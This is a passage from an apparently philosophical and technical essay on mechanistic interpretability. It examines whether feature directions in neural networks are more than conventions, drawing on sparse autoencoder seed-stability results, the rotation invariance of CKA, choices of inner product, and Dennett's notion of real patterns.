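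SAEs trained with different seeds shared 42% of about 33,000 latents for an MLP in Pythia-160M, and 30% of about 131,000 for an MLP in Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. Some of these unmatched latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its similarity to the latent it was matched to in another SAE was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a list of the features the model really uses.

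The most informative reply so far is Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues' *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream, again changing only the seed, and measured how often each latent reappeared. About 52% had a close match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% had one in at most 5%. On average, a latent reappeared about 75% of the time. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and dictionary size and compared only decoder directions.

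The unstable latents also mattered less to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Removing them did little damage to either, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable ones because they were active less often. Many responded to surface details such as fragments of words. However, the unstable latents from different seeds occupied much the same subspace, so the SAEs seemed to have learned different axes for the same region.

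The choice of nonlinearity had a large effect on stability. These SAEs had similar numbers of active latents per token:

| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU, which zeroes values below a learned threshold | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

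The dictionary that reconstructed the activations least well was the most reproducible. Reproducibility therefore depends partly on the tool, so we cannot treat the percentage of stable latents as the percentage of real features.

Researchers can improve consistency. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should measure it routinely, and report that TopK SAEs with suitable design choices scored 0.80 out of 1 on language-model activations. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several seeds, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. With more training alone, about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

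Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that good reconstruction does not reliably indicate that an SAE's latents have settled. They compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Google's Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, but only 2% of latents met the strict matching criterion, rising to 29% at 50 million tokens.

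Even 29% may be an overestimate. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs whose dictionaries may resemble each other because they all started from one seed.

An SAE would have to find particular directions under certain conditions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) reports recent proofs that SAEs recover the true features if those features are sparse enough and, in one of the proofs, if no two of their directions have a positive inner product. But *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that a sparse description need not be unique when directions in the dictionary are too similar, and that it is not well understood whether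 SAEs learn dictionaries that avoid this.

### Measures that cannot detect axes

A neuron display can make ordinary axes look special. Similarity measures that ignore rotation can instead hide a privileged basis. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best known of these measures, centered kernel alignment (CKA), for comparing networks.

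Suppose X and Y hold two networks' activations on the same inputs, with one row per input, one column per unit, and each column's average subtracted. The linear version, as *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) gives it, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If we rotate the second network's activations, Y becomes YQ for some rotation Q. The numerator then contains XᵀYQ, and multiplying a matrix by a rotation does not change the sum of its squared entries. The same is true of the denominator, so CKA stays exactly the same.

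For example, suppose a layer with two units gives the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) on four inputs, so each unit is zero on half of them. If we rotate the layer by 45 degrees, every entry becomes about 0.71 or −0.71, so neither unit is ever zero. The CKA between the two layers is nevertheless 1, its highest possible value. If X contains the original activations and Y the rotated ones, XᵀX and YᵀY are both twice the identity matrix and XᵀY is twice a rotation matrix, so the numerator of CKA is 8 and the denominator is √8 × √8 = 8.

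Godfrey and colleagues' networks could not fully recover from a rotation applied just before a nonlinearity, yet CKA between the original and rotated activations would be 1. A high CKA score therefore cannot show that the axes are arbitrary.

Kornblith and colleagues chose this design because measures that also ignore stretching cannot make meaningful comparisons when a layer has more dimensions than there are data points. CKA, by contrast, could reliably identify corresponding layers in networks trained from different starting weights, a task that requires no information about axes.

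CKA ignores rotations, but it still depends on how two networks arrange their features as well as on which features they share. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) consider two networks that represent the same n features in m dimensions, each using its own independent random directions. If m is much smaller than n, CKA is approximately m/n. With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, it would be only about 0.1, although the features are identical. This is because the angles between features differ across the two networks, and a rotation cannot change those angles. In real networks, the directions may be less independent, in which case the score would be higher.

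### Testing whether a tool found its basis or imposed it

The rotation control repeats an analysis in randomly rotated axes. If the results get worse, the native axes have some property that the analysis can detect and random axes lack. The control does not identify the cause, which could be a nonlinearity, an optimiser, or a single outlier coordinate.

The results may fail to get worse because the measure is too easy to satisfy, as it was when people judged rows of images by eye, or because the sample is too small. With 25 coordinates, Bolukbasi and colleagues' figure of 80% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so a modest advantage for the native axes could have gone unnoticed. The special directions may also lie between the axes, as in the earlier example of 100 sparse signals spread evenly over 100 axes, and the control would miss them altogether.

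Some tools give the same result whether or not the activations are rotated, so the rotation control cannot fail for them. CKA gives the same score in any rotated axes, and PCA finds the same directions. Rotation also leaves an SAE's training objective unchanged, although it may affect the optimiser. If an SAE learns the same dictionary from rotated activations, the dictionary does not come from the stored axes, but it could still come from the SAE's size, penalty or nonlinearity.

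A better test for SAEs is to compare training runs with different seeds. If a latent disappears when we change only the starting weights, the activations and the analyst's settings did not determine it. There may still have been a real feature to find. Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of them confined to one plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The features in the plane were as real as the others, but the SAEs could not separate them.

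Agreement between seeds can mislead too, because every run shares the same settings. If the penalty favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square", it may do so for every seed. PCA, for example, uses no random starting weights, so it always finds the same directions in the same data, even when those directions are mixtures of the signals that produced the data. Changing the dictionary size, as Leask and colleagues did, tests the effect of a setting that a comparison of seeds holds fixed.

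When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised network, the proportion of stable latents fell sharply, so the stability they found in the trained GPT-2 depends on something the model learned. Automatic explanations of the latents could still score highly, however. The scores are based on whether a description predicts where a latent is active, which is a stricter test than naming a pattern in ten examples, but they did not reliably distinguish a trained network from an untrained one.

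The native basis is still a reasonable default in some parts of a network. In an MLP, the columns of the array stored after the nonlinearity are the neurons, so a display that takes one column at a time uses the axes on which the nonlinearity acts. That is a reason to use those axes even if the analyst chose them only for convenience. The same code applied to the residual stream lacks this justification, but the two displays look identical, so an analyst has to know where in the network the array came from.

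## Which sense would make a feature direction more than a convention

Suppose an analyst reports that (0.6, 0.8) is a network's feature direction for Python code. She has made three choices, any of which might be conventional. She wrote the direction with these two numbers, picked it out from the other directions in the space, and said that it represents Python code.

### Numbers, directions and features

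The direction's coordinates are a convention. Poincaré (1902), in *Non-Euclidean geometries*, compared asking whether Euclidean geometry is true with asking whether Cartesian coordinates are true and polar coordinates false. He thought that neither question has any meaning, and that one geometry can only be more convenient than another. Whether or not this holds for geometry, it holds for coordinates, because rotating the axes and the weights together can change the direction's coordinates to (1, 0) without changing the network's function.

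*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) points out that a measurement can be a property of the network's function only if it keeps its value under every change of coordinates that preserves the function. The number of nonzero coordinates fails this test. But passing it is not enough to single out a direction as a feature. If we picked two neurons at random and added their incoming weights, the resulting direction would rotate with the network in every rotated copy, yet nobody would expect it to be a feature.

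Picking out a direction is also different from saying what it represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes a representation as an internal component whose function is to drive appropriate behaviour by carrying information about things outside the system. Philosophers distinguish this component, the vehicle, from what it represents, the content. Most technical definitions of "feature" concern the vehicle. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four definitions in current use: single neurons, directions, the elements of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and nodes in a circuit. Defining features as neurons, for example, specifies which directions count as features but not what any of them represents.

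An analyst can be right about the vehicle and wrong about the content, or the reverse. The LessWrong post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* makes a similar point in a reply to a reader. A network might compute with directions that people find very hard to understand, or it might represent familiar concepts in a format more complicated than a direction.

### From neuron axes to features

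An argument from architectural privilege has to get from the network's operations to its features:

1. A coordinatewise nonlinearity distinguishes the neuron axes from all other directions in its layer.
2. If a layer's operations distinguish a direction, singling it out is not a convention relative to the facts about those operations.
3. The directions that a layer's operations distinguish are its feature directions.
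4. Therefore, treating the neuron axes as feature directions is not a convention.

The first premise is the intertwiner result, and the second follows from the definition of "conventional". Together they imply that the neuron axes are more than a convention. Only the third premise is about features, and it can't be true of every layer, because the first two also hold for an untrained layer with random weights.

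If we restrict the third premise to trained networks, it becomes an empirical claim. Godfrey and colleagues only "speculate" in their abstract that the symmetries of ReLU justify studying single neurons, but in their conclusion they claim experimental evidence for it. The evidence is that rotating the axes made units less interpretable only when the network kept its final ReLU. Some details of the comparison fit this reading poorly. In ConvNeXt, which has no ReLU at that point, the number of interpretable units rose as they rotated the axes, but it should not have changed if the basis was not privileged. The networks without the ReLU also had far fewer interpretable units in any basis, so its absence seems to affect more than alignment with the axes.

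Defining a feature as whatever a neuron responds to, provided the task uses that neuron, would also secure the third premise. Yamins and Nayebi's theorem would then imply that, under its conditions, separately trained networks share features. The argument becomes valid, but "feature" no longer means what the analyst meant. If a neuron responded to both academic citations and Korean text, the combination would count as one feature by definition, and the analyst would still not know whether any direction represents Python code.

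Even a perfect match between a feature and an axis would not settle what the feature represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) illustrates the problem with an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Seeing a dog causes a certain brain activation, but so do the pattern of light the dog reflects and the image on the retina. Why does the activation represent the dog rather than the light? And if a horse in poor lighting causes the same activation, has the brain mistaken a horse for a dog, or does the activation represent "dog, or horse in poor lighting"? The same questions arise for a neuron in an image classifier, whose axis is the same whichever answer we give.

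Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske answered that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. For a neuron, this would presumably be whatever training shaped it to detect. That helps with the horse, since training would have penalised the network for confusing horses with dogs. It helps less with the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cats and the fronts of cars. Training rewarded that neuron for helping to label cats and cars, but if Cammarata is right, it helped by detecting a V-shaped contour, so its function could be described either way.

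David Lewis's distinction between natural and unnatural properties might settle such cases from outside the network. According to *Carving Nature/Conceptual Models at Joints Using Thinging Machines* (2025), Lewis held that natural properties, such as mass and charge, objectively "carve reality at the joints". If being a dog is more natural than being a dog or a badly lit horse, we have a reason to prefer the simpler content. But this is a fact about animals, and although it could help us choose between two descriptions of a direction, it does not determine which direction to describe. A network trained to make predictions may also rely on very unnatural properties if they predict well.

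### From activation statistics to features

The argument from statistical privilege starts with the data instead:

1. Over some set of inputs, the activations along a direction stand out from those along other directions by some criterion.
2. This is a fact about the network and the inputs, whoever measures it.
3. A direction that stands out by this criterion is a feature direction.
4. Therefore, treating it as a feature direction is not a convention.

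Leading directions can depend on the inputs without being a convention, just as a median age depends on which population we mean. Guda's short questions and story openings have different leading directions, and both results are facts. But an analyst who speaks of the network's leading directions in general, without mentioning the inputs, needs a reason to prefer one set of inputs. The training data are the best choice, because they shaped the weights.

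The criterion is harder to justify. Suppose a three-dimensional activation space contains three independent signals along perpendicular directions. The first is Gaussian with variance 9. The second is 10 or −10 on 1% of inputs and 1 or −1 on the rest. The third is zero on 90% of inputs and 3 or −3 on the rest. Each signal is positive as often as it is negative.

| Signal | Variance | Kurtosis | Inputs on which it is zero |
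|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 9 | 3 | None |
| Usually 1 or −1 | 1.99 | About 25.5 | None |
| Usually zero | 0.9 | 10 | 90% |

Of all the directions in this space, the first signal's has the most variance, the second's has the heaviest tails, and the third's is most often zero. The data determine the answer once we choose a criterion, but the choice of criterion is ours. We could count all three directions as features here because each belongs to a separate signal, but that would not work in general. If the signals' directions were not perpendicular, the direction of greatest variance would usually be a mixture of signals.

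### The choice of inner product

Variance also depends on how we measure length. We can choose that measure freely before an ordinary linear layer, but not in a residual stream with RMSNorm. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) concludes that when any invertible change of coordinates preserves the function, cosine similarity is a property of the chosen coordinates rather than of the model.

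The choice of inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles, can affect whether a feature has a single direction. Suppose feature A adds (1, 0) to the state for each unit of strength, and feature B adds (1, 1). If A has strength 2 and B has strength 3, the state is (5, 3). To recover A's strength, the next layer needs the weights (1, −1), which give 5 − 3 = 2. So the network writes A along (1, 0) but reads it along (1, −1), 45 degrees away, and either could be called A's direction.

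The directions in which the network reads and writes A coincide if A and B are perpendicular, and we can make A and B perpendicular by changing the inner product. In this example, we can measure angles after applying a linear map that keeps (1, 0) fixed and sends (1, 1) to (0, 1). In the new coordinates, the weights that read A are (1, 0), which is also the direction in which the network writes A.

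Researchers have proposed general versions of this. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses a "causal inner product", under which concepts that can vary independently should be perpendicular. In practice, this product adjusts for the covariance of the unembedding vectors, because correlations in the data can distort ordinary angles. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) defines an "atomic inner product" as one under which a representation's basic units, its atoms, are perpendicular to one another.

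These definitions are useful for calculation, but the right angles aren't evidence that we have found the correct units, because we chose the inner product to produce them. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a partial check, which measured the angles between representations of 128 randomly chosen Wikidata entities in several language models. The angles consistently deviated from 90 degrees under the ordinary inner product but centred close to 90 under the atomic one. This shows that the ordinary inner product reflects a direction common to many states. The result is weak evidence for the atoms, since any inner product that evened out the activations across directions would push unrelated states towards right angles.

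Whitening a matrix before training a dictionary on it can completely change the features the dictionary learns. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes training dictionaries on a model's unembedding matrix with and without whitening. The two versions had entirely different features, and the researchers found no coherent meaning in those from the unwhitened matrix. This is a reason to whiten, but it assumes the right features are ones people can recognise.

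### Patterns that shorten a description

Even if the data don't determine a criterion, we might still have good reasons to choose one. In the preface to *Science and Hypothesis*, Poincaré similarly calls the principles of geometry conventions but adds that they "are not arbitrary". He thought that experiments guide the choice and that Euclidean geometry is the simplest in itself, not just for minds like ours. Someone who prefers sparse directions could defend that choice in the same way.

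*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) offers a way to make "simplest" precise. Its examples are small pictures made of black and white dots. One can describe any picture by listing every dot, but if it shows five black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions is shorter. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows some description shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone finds it.

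We can apply this to the earlier example of 100 independent signals, each zero on 95% of inputs and otherwise equally likely to be a or −a. Because each signal is nearly always zero, an efficient code needs about 0.34 bits on average to record it, or about 34 bits for a whole state. If we spread the signals evenly over 100 axes and encode each coordinate separately, each coordinate takes about 3.2 bits and the state about 320. A code that used the relations between the coordinates could do better, but to reach 34 bits it would in effect have to recover the signals.

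By this standard, the sparse directions are a real pattern in the activations, whether or not any analyst looks for them. This is the best argument for the statistical sense. But by Dennett's standard, every pattern that shortens the description is real, not only the one that shortens it most. The principal axes of an elongated cloud also qualify, since coordinates with little variance can be recorded in fewer digits. Two analysts might prefer different patterns because one wants a short description and the other wants few errors. Dennett accepts this and leaves the choice between two equally real patterns to the observer.

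### From the analyst's tools to features

An argument from analyst-relative privilege would go as follows:

1. An analyst's tool displays or learns a certain direction.
2. The result makes sense to her.
3. Therefore, treating it as a feature direction is not a convention.

A tool starting from a direction does not make that direction more than a convention, and no further fact about the tool could. A different tool would have started from other directions in the same network. Sean Goedecke asks on his blog what it means for a pattern of activation to be in the brain, or the model, as opposed to "in the tool". The pattern is in the tool if its direction is special only because a tool starts from it.

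An analyst can choose a direction for convenience and then discover that it predicts something. Dennett imagines two people who bet on the next item in a series, each using a different pattern. If both patterns are real, both people get rich. He contrasts this with astrology, which also finds elaborate patterns in events, though nobody has made money by betting on them. The philosopher McAllister describes Dennett's tests for a real pattern as economy of description and projectability, meaning whether the pattern holds in new cases.

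A list of top examples provides little evidence of projectability, because the analyst names the direction after seeing the list. She should test the name by using it to predict which new texts will activate the direction and what the model will do if she adds the direction to its state. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports that many automatically labelled autoencoder features had labels that did not match the texts that activated them or the effects of steering with them. The paper also warns that published examples tend to be the most successful ones, so we don't know how common these mismatches are.

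When a direction passes such tests, its predictive success gives the analyst a good reason to keep it. That reason would be just as good if she had drawn the direction at random.

### What later layers read

A realist about features thinks that some directions belong to the network's own way of representing things. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a model acquires conceptual understanding when it forms features as directions in its activation space. Their argument depends on something like realism, because directions that were only an analyst's convention would be poor evidence about what the model understands.

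The realist's best reply to the problem of choosing a criterion is that the rest of the network already determines one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a feature as a geometric structure whose activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. Causal relevance is the important part for this reply because it depends on the later weights.

In the earlier example, a state contained cat with strength 3 and car with strength 4, and a linear layer gave no reason to prefer these features to their sum and difference. Suppose the next layer instead has two neurons that compute ReLU(cat − 1) and ReLU(car − 1).

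| Change to the state | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 |
| Raise cat by 1, keep car fixed | 3 | 3 |
| Raise car by 1, keep cat fixed | 2 | 4 |
| Raise the sum by 1, keep the difference fixed | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Each neuron depends on one quantity if we describe the state by cat and car, but on two if we describe it by their sum and difference. The same is true in a rotated copy of the network. This depends on the ReLUs, because without them we could mix the two outputs as freely as the inputs. The next layer's architecturally privileged basis therefore helps single out directions in a space that has no privileged axes of its own.

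This gives the realist a fact that favours cat and car over their mixtures, but only in a network where neurons read cat and car separately and none reads a mixture. If a third neuron computes ReLU(cat + car − 5), it reads the sum. A real layer contains thousands of neurons with different incoming weights, and those weights may not lie along a small set of directions.

A single neuron also does not determine which direction to add in an experiment. If we write changes as (cat, car), the first neuron responds in the same way to (1, 0) and (1, 1), because both raise cat by 1. Only the second neuron's output differs between them. An analyst who adds a direction and sees the expected change in one output still has to check what else has changed.

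Sometimes an experiment of this kind can't distinguish between two candidate directions. If no later layer uses the third coordinate, adding (1, 0, 0) has the same effect as adding (1, 0, 5), so the choice between them is a convention relative to the model's output. (Normalisation usually prevents the effects from being exactly equal, because the extra length shrinks the other coordinates.) We might still prefer one for the statistical reason that it resembles states the network reaches.

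*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defends realism more generally by adapting the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of our best scientific theories would be a miracle if the things they describe did not exist. Likewise, the paper argues, if an account in terms of features keeps making correct predictions, the best explanation is that the features are real. The paper uses this argument partly because it is unclear whether a feature's reality can be tested directly.

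The argument is reasonable when one explanation predicts much better than its rivals, but it is much less helpful when two sets of directions predict equally well, because it then supports both.

### When several choices predict equally well

An instrumentalist treats feature directions as tools for prediction and does not ask which of two equally good tools is the true one. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) suggests that if networks discover real patterns, different architectures should arrive at the same ones. Such convergence would support realism, but separately trained networks can share a representation without sharing a unique way to divide it into directions.

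Dennett and Donald Davidson both thought that two people could interpret someone's beliefs differently without either being wrong. Davidson compared this to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit and Celsius, where readings of 32 and 0 describe the same temperature and so don't disagree. Dennett thought that rival interpretations could differ more than this. Two people might each predict a friend's behaviour well over many years, yet make conflicting predictions about what she will order at dinner. Each would treat their own occasional mistakes as noise, and there might be no deeper fact that made one interpretation correct.

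Rotated copies of a network are like Davidson's temperature scales. Once we know the rotation, we can translate every statement about one copy into a statement about the other. Rival feature directions can be more like Dennett's interpreters. Suppose two analysts use different directions to predict whether a model will continue 100 new texts with Python code. Both are right about 85 texts and both are wrong about 5. They disagree about the other 10, and each is right about half of those, so each scores 90%. If neither can find a pattern in her mistakes, the scores give no reason to prefer either direction.

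This problem could arise in practice with autoencoders trained from different seeds, because they learn some different directions even when they reconstruct the activations about equally well.

With a network, unlike a person, we can run the model on any disputed text and trace every weight involved. This settles the individual prediction, but it doesn't show which simplified description we should use for the next thousand texts. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentators on language models and linguistics, takes a similar position. It accepts Dennett's account of real patterns and is enthusiastic about mechanistic interpretability, but doubts that interpretability will give clean answers about "which algorithms are the real ones".

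Showing that two directions could tie doesn't show that they do. Two directions with the same score on ordinary text might have very different effects when we add them to the state or remove them. The instrumentalist should have to show that they still tie after such experiments, just as the realist should have to show that the experiments separate them. The experiments do separate the directions in the cat and car example, but we don't yet know whether they would for most directions that researchers have named in language models.

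### Conventions by degrees

The finding that a language model's stored coordinates are "partially canonical", better than random axes but well short of the best ones, suggests that a direction can be partly a convention. The discussion so far has treated it as either a convention or not. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the finding reflects a compromise between limiting interference, by concentrating each property in a few units, and fitting more properties into a state of fixed size, by spreading them out. They did not test whether concentration reduces interference.

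In the strict sense, their result shows that the stored axes are not a convention relative to the matching scores, because replacing them with random axes lowers the scores. Other axes raise the scores further, so the result does not show that the stored axes are the right ones.

In one of Dennett's dot pictures, a quarter of the dots are wrong but the picture still contains five bars, and we can report the pattern together with its level of noise. Similarly, we can ask how much we lose by replacing one direction with another. If we lose nothing, the choice is a convention. Rotating a ReLU layer lowers accuracy even after retraining, while rotating a language model's stored axes lowers its match with other models by only about 0.02.

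These losses are not on a common scale, so we can't use them to call a direction, say, 30% conventional. The best axes also depend on the target, since a rotation that fits grammatical properties may not fit brain responses. The graded view is most useful when we state what is lost and by which measure.

### Four cases

The table applies the three senses to four directions that an analyst might encounter.

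| Direction | Architectural | Statistical | Analyst-relative | More than a convention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The axis of a ReLU neuron | Yes | Usually after the ReLU, because the neuron is often exactly zero | Yes, standard displays start there | The axis is. Whether it represents a particular property needs separate evidence |
| An outlier coordinate of the residual stream | No, once we fold the gains into the next matrix | Yes, its values are unusually large | Yes, it is a column of the stored array | The direction is, relative to the activations. Its value often says little about the text |
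| A sparse direction off the axes that later layers read | No, but the neurons that read it have privileged axes | Yes, if we use sparsity as the criterion | Partly, if a dictionary's settings helped to select it | Yes, if interventions favour it over nearby alternatives. Its label needs further tests |
| A random direction with coherent top examples | No | Not compared with other random directions | Yes, the analyst drew it and named it | No, unless it also makes successful predictions that other random directions do not |

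In a ReLU layer, one kind of privilege can be mistaken for another. A neuron outputs exactly zero whenever its input is negative, while the activation along a typical direction that mixes several neurons is rarely zero. This happens even when the layer's weights are random, so sparse activity along a neuron's axis is not by itself evidence that the neuron has learned a feature.

Whether the outlier coordinate is conventional depends on whether we mean its size or its position. A rotated copy of the network would keep the large component but move it off the axes, where a plot of single coordinates might not show it. The component's size is therefore a fact about the network, but its position on a particular stored axis depends on this copy and how it was trained.

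The sparse off-axis direction is the strongest candidate for a feature, although the architecture does not privilege it where it lies. Its sparsity gives the analyst a reason to examine it, but the main evidence would be that later layers use it. She would need to show that adding the direction has the predicted effect, that nearby directions produce this effect less well, and that the direction reappears when she changes the dictionary's seed and size. If several directions worked equally well, she could still say that the network represents the property, but her choice of one exact direction would be partly a convention.

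The random direction is unlikely to pass the same tests, though it could. In a stream with 768 coordinates, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with any given feature direction. Adding it to the state would therefore change many features slightly, and there is little reason to expect the result to match the name the analyst took from ten sentences.
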